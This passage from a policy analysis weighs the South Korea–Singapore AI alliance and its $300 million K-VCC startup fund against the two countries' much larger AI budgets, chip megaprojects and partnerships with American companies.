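South Korea's government planned to spend about $16 billion on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, which is roughly K-VCC's whole $300 million target every week. The alliance can't do much to change either country's overall position in AI. It could still matter to a few dozen startups, because most of the larger sums pay for chip factories and data centres, which don't help a small company find customers in Southeast Asia.

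### The strategic case

President Lee argued that the two countries could lead in specific areas even though the United States and China lead the industry overall. Besides AI for manufacturing, he mentioned "human-centric research and development" and new applications, and he wanted a "strategic industrial partnership" that went beyond exchanging technology, according to Ten News.

He was right that a country can lead in one part of the industry, since South Korea already leads in memory chips. A partnership between the chipmaker SK hynix and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is valued at more than $500 billion, according to *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026). But South Korea built its lead without Singapore, so that lead is better evidence for specialising than for this alliance.

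The alliance makes more sense in fields where each country has something the other lacks. Manufacturing is a reasonable candidate. South Korea has far more factories, while Singapore hosts the regional offices of multinationals that could use a successful product in their plants in other countries.

So far, the two governments have mostly invested in this field separately. South Korea's budget proposal included 2.6 trillion won (about $2 billion) for demonstrations of physical AI, another term for embodied AI (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*). The SME ministry has another 172.8 billion won to test physical AI at small manufacturers (방, 2026, *중기부 "3대 메가프로젝트 소외 해결"...내년 예산 18.3조 국회 통과*).

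In May 2026, Singapore announced an Nvidia research lab with manufacturing as a main application, and a district where companies can test robots in public spaces. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) names eight companies involved in the robot work, including the Chinese firms Unitree and Slamtec but no Korean ones. The absence of Korean companies is weak evidence against Lee's argument, because the summit had taken place less than three months earlier, but Singapore clearly has other partners.

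Balakrishnan's argument for using AI widely, without necessarily building the largest models, has held up well. A hospital in Singapore can rent the same leading model as a hospital in California without paying to train it. The hospital's gains then depend largely on how well it fits the model into its work.

But hospitals in most other countries can rent the same model, so widespread use gives Singapore and South Korea an advantage only if they are quicker or better at it than others. One reason they might be, which Balakrishnan pointed to, is that both have ageing populations and shrinking workforces. Software that let one nurse safely look after more patients would have eager buyers in both countries, and a company could learn from one health system before selling to the other.

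South Korea also wants AI to be used widely, but it plans to spend heavily on building large models too. The science ministry requested 5.6 trillion won for top-level models and related technology in 2027, about three times the 1.9 trillion won it requested for AI services and their use, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). Of the money for models, 3.85 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. At that price, K-VCC's $300 million would buy about 1,000.

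The government's 10,000 chips may not be enough to catch up with the leaders. SK Telecom, a private Korean company, plans a 2-gigawatt data centre with the same generation of chips. If each chip took 3 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the centre could run more than 600,000 of them, over 60 times as many as the government's project.

South Korea still has a good reason to want its own model. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lee called it a national strategic asset in his budget speech. Even if it weren't the best in the world, a domestic model would give Korean companies and agencies a fallback if a foreign supplier raised its prices or withdrew access. But Singapore can contribute little to this project because its officials consider the country unsuited to training frontier models. South Korea's most expensive AI software project therefore falls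 outside the alliance.

### Comparing the money

The sums people compare with the $300 million fund include yearly budgets, multi-year plans, and company deals that are partly sales. The conversions below use 1,330 won to the US dollar, close to the rate in The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). They also use S$1.27 to the US dollar, based on Jun's reporting on the September budget proposal and The Straits Times' *South Korea proposes record $761b 2027 budget to supercharge AI investment* (2026).

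| Type | What the money is for | US dollars | Period | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | South Korea: AI and the three megaprojects | $16 billion | 2027 | Government request |
| Annual budget | South Korea: AI research and development | $3 billion | 2027 | Passed |
| Annual budget | South Korea: KVIC's fund of funds | $830 million | 2027 | Passed |
| Annual public-private investment | South Korea: Public Growth Fund, AI-related sectors | Over $7.5 billion | 2027 | Planned |
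| Multi-year public plan | K-VCC, including outside investors' money | $300 million | By 2030 | Target |
| Multi-year public plan | South Korea's joint research programme | $38 million | Five years from 2027 | Promised |
| Multi-year public plan | Singapore: public AI research | Over $790 million | 2025 to 2030 | Under way |
| Company pledge | South Korea: chip and AI megaprojects announced in June | About $670 billion | Several years | Announced |
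| Company pledge | SK Group's chip supply agreements | $750 billion | Five years | Agreed |
| Company pledge | Samsung's partnership with Broadcom | $200 billion | To 2030 | MOU |
| Company pledge | OpenAI's commitment to Singapore | Over $235 million | None announced | MOU |

The government requested 21.3 trillion won for the three megaprojects (semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres). That is 97.2% more than in 2026 and about 53 times the K-VCC target. Part of the money would go towards power, water and industrial sites. The final amount may differ, because the National Assembly cut 6.2 trillion won from the overall budget and added 10.3 trillion before passing it, as 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*.

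The 53-fold difference understates the gap in public spending because K-VCC's target covers several years and includes private money. If the South Korean state supplied half of the $300 million in equal instalments from 2027 to 2030, it would pay $37.5 million a year. The 2027 request is more than 400 times that amount.

The June announcement is harder to convert to dollars because the won has strengthened a lot since then. Reuters put it at more than $576 billion, including 800 trillion won from Samsung, SK Hynix and their suppliers for new chip factories, in a report the South China Morning Post also published as *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026). Reuters's figures imply a rate of about 1,540 won to the dollar. At the December rate, the same plan comes to about $670 billion.

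A month later, in his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Lee said the June plan was worth about 4,700 trillion won ($3.5 trillion), about five times the Reuters figure and nearly six times South Korea's 2027 budget. He gave no breakdown, and the total may include company investments planned much further ahead. The Reuters figure is safer to use, and even that is over 2,000 times the K-VCC target.

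In July, Korean companies announced $950 billion of partnerships in San Francisco. SK's supply agreements account for $750 billion of this, and Samsung's partnership with Broadcom, an American chip company, accounts for the rest. Much of the total is money that foreign customers would pay for Korean chips, so it is closer to future revenue than to investment. It also shouldn't be added to the June total, because the June plan pays for factories and the July deals include sales of chips those factories might make.

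Comparing the alliance with smaller programmes gives a better idea of what it might do. KVIC's domestic fund of funds will receive a record 1.1 trillion won in 2027, up from 820 billion in 2026. K-VCC's full target is a little over a third of the 2027 amount, so it would be a modest but not trivial addition to South Korea's support for startups.

The joint research programme is very small beside South Korea's AI research funding and less so beside Singapore's. *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026) reports that South Korea's final 2027 budget has 4 trillion won for AI research and development across the government. The joint programme's 10 billion won a year would be 0.25% of that. Over its full term, the programme is worth about 5% of Singapore's national AI research plan. If South Korea let Singaporean teams receive some of the money, those teams would notice it much more than their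 Korean partners would.

South Korea's large AI budgets also depend on an unusually good period for chipmakers. The government is creating a Future Fund from extra chip tax revenue, though lawmakers cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that the tax windfalls may disappear from 2029, a year before K-VCC is due to reach full size. K-VCC would cost little to maintain in leaner years, but it would also be easy to cut because few Korean voters have heard of it.

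### Agreements with other partners

Singapore's largest AI agreements since the summit have been with American companies. In May, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to a programme for applying AI, training people and widening access to the technology. That is about $235 million, nearly as much as South Korea hopes K-VCC will raise in total. Google expanded its work with the Singapore government through a national AI partnership, which also covers training and security.

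These agreements suit Balakrishnan's strategy and could help the alliance. If Singaporean companies get used to buying AI tools, Korean startups will have more potential customers. The Nvidia lab will work on cheaper, more energy-efficient AI computing and on robots, and Korean chip designers could contribute to both.

Larger AI investments also make South Korea a less important partner for Singapore. A Singaporean hospital that wants an AI assistant can now get help from OpenAI or Google, which have better-known products and more money for training and support. A Korean startup would do better to offer something those companies don't, such as software for a specific medical scanner or a robot that delivers medicines.

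South Korea also turned to the United States in July. SK's and Samsung's deals are for chips, while Naver, a Korean internet company, announced $10 billion of AI data centres around the world with Nvidia and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield. Lee offered South Korea as a "global AI test bed and production platform", where companies could try out AI in factories, cities and logistics centres.

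That offer overlaps with Singapore's aim, which IMDA describes as becoming a trusted hub where companies develop, test and deploy AI. An American robot maker choosing where to run its first Asian trial might consider both countries. South Korea could offer more and larger factories, while Singapore could offer a busy public district with an exemption from some transport rules. The two countries could share the work by testing a robot in a Korean factory and then among pedestrians in Singapore, but neither government appears to have proposed this.

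Lee called his November proposal to ASEAN the ASEAN-ROK (Republic of Korea) AI Companionship Initiative (Yi, 2026, *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN*). He doesn't appear to have attached a budget or a list of projects.

This could make the alliance with Singapore redundant if Korean officials set up separate programmes with each ASEAN member, since Singapore would then be one of eleven partners. The alliance could become more useful if they use Singapore as a base for regional work and build on the relationships they already have. Singapore will have some influence over which approach they take as ASEAN's chair in 2027.

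Singapore also has technology that would help Lee keep the promise he made in San Francisco to help other countries develop AI suited to their languages, cultures and industries. MERaLiON, a speech model from a Singaporean public research institute, works in Southeast Asian languages and recognizes tone as well as words. The institute plans to offer it through the cloud and on users' own devices. A Korean company that sells customer service software could use it to enter the Indonesian market without collecting thousands of hours of recordings itself.

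The United States is also interested in the Southeast Asian market. At the same event in May, ASEAN's digital ministers met US officials and executives from Amazon and Google to discuss how American companies could help small businesses in the region use AI. Lee's initiative therefore has to compete with companies whose products many of those businesses already use.

### Is the alliance too small?

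The alliance's most obvious weakness is the small size of its fund, though no analyst appears to have published a detailed case against the alliance. $300 million is too little to build a chip factory, train a leading model, or give many startups enough money to compete with large American companies. At an average of $5 million per company, the fund could back at most 60, before fees.

But the big Korean projects don't serve most small companies well either. Small firms told the SME minister that they feared being left out of the three megaprojects. The National Assembly responded by adding 200 billion won to a state guarantee fund that helps small suppliers borrow. That should help a company that makes parts for a chip factory, but it does little for a startup that wants to sell software abroad.

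Foreign venture capital is a better yardstick for K-VCC than the national AI budget. If K-VCC reached its target with 20% public money and invested evenly over four years, it would add $60 million of outside money a year, about 40% of the $148 million that foreigners invested in South Korean startups in 2023. This is the best case, because it assumes that all the outside money would come from abroad and go to Korean startups. Still, K-VCC could make a visible difference to the problem it was originally meant to solve.

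Lim Jung-wook's call for more global capital, which the journalist Lee reported, also supports this reply. Even a small fund can bring in a few foreign investors who introduce startups to customers and, later, to buyers.

### Too many similar programmes

South Korea has several other public funds for AI. The Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money, will invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). The government also plans a 20 trillion won vehicle for critical industries at its sovereign wealth fund, as Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea set to enhance KIC's role in strengthening AI development*.

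K-VCC can coexist with the larger funds because it would make much smaller investments. A 20 trillion won fund would need to make 2,000 investments of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) each to spend its money, so its managers will probably prefer large companies and infrastructure. K-VCC is more similar to KVIC's older foreign programme, and would mainly add a fund that KVIC manages itself.

Overlap is a more serious problem for the alliance's planned network. The two governments are already setting up a body on digital cooperation, their research agencies are planning joint projects, and Lee has now promised an initiative for the whole region. The same few officials and company representatives could attend all of these. The planned digital body could also invite companies and universities when it needed their advice, which would avoid setting up another organisation. That would answer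 the best argument for the network, which is that companies and universities don't normally sit on government committees.

### Dependence on American technology

Both countries rely heavily on the United States for AI. Singapore is working with OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and even South Korea's national model will need Nvidia chips. South Korea also set up a company in June to manage its pledge to invest $350 billion in the United States, according to CNA's *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge* (2026). A US decision to restrict exports of AI chips, or access to the best models, could hurt both countries at once, and their alliance does not protect them against this.

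South Korea is partly protected because the dependence is mutual. Nvidia's AI systems need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that SK hynix makes, so cutting South Korea off would hurt American companies too. Singapore doesn't have comparable leverage, and a partnership with South Korea gives it some only if the Koreans are willing to use theirs on its behalf.

The alliance's focus on applications makes dependence on American suppliers a little less of a problem. A company can design its product to switch between models, including ones it can download and run on its own computers. If an American supplier doubled its prices, a Korean hiring tool could move to another model after some testing. The tool would still need chips, and for most uses those would still come from Nvidia. Korean designers such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions offer alternatives, and a large Singaporean customer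 for their chips would do more to reduce dependence on Nvidia than anything the alliance has announced.

### Competition for investors

In July, Lee became the first South Korean president to meet leading Silicon Valley venture firms in person to seek investment in Korean startups, according to 성 (2026), *역대 첫 실리콘밸리 VC 세일즈…李 대통령, '460조' 꿈의 투자자들과 K스타트업 연결*. The firms included Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. They said they wanted to invest more in Korean AI companies and signed an MOU on investment cooperation with South Korea's National Pension Service, according to 이 (2026), *"한국 AI에 투자 더 늘린다"…실리콘밸리 톱 VC, 국민연금과 맞손*.

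If those firms invest directly in Seoul, they won't need K-VCC. They might also take the startups K-VCC's other investors most want. A founder with an offer from Sequoia has little reason to prefer a new government-backed fund in Singapore, and K-VCC could be left with companies the American firms turned down.

This is less of a threat than it looks, because the leading American firms back only a small share of the startups they see. They may also want Korean companies to concentrate on the American market. K-VCC could serve startups with better prospects in Southeast Asia, where an investor with contacts in Jakarta or Bangkok may be more useful than a famous one in California. Singaporean banks and Asian family offices, which manage the money of wealthy families, would be natural investors in such a fund. But the SME ministry would have to make serving these startups K-VCC's purpose.

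Korean and Singaporean startups may also compete for K-VCC's money. Korean taxpayers helped to raise that money, but whatever goes to a Singaporean company is no longer available to a Korean one. The ministry could avoid some of this conflict by favouring companies that operate in both countries, such as a Korean robot maker with a Singaporean software partner. Joint ventures like A2Z's already exist, but there may not be enough of them for a $300 million fund to invest in.
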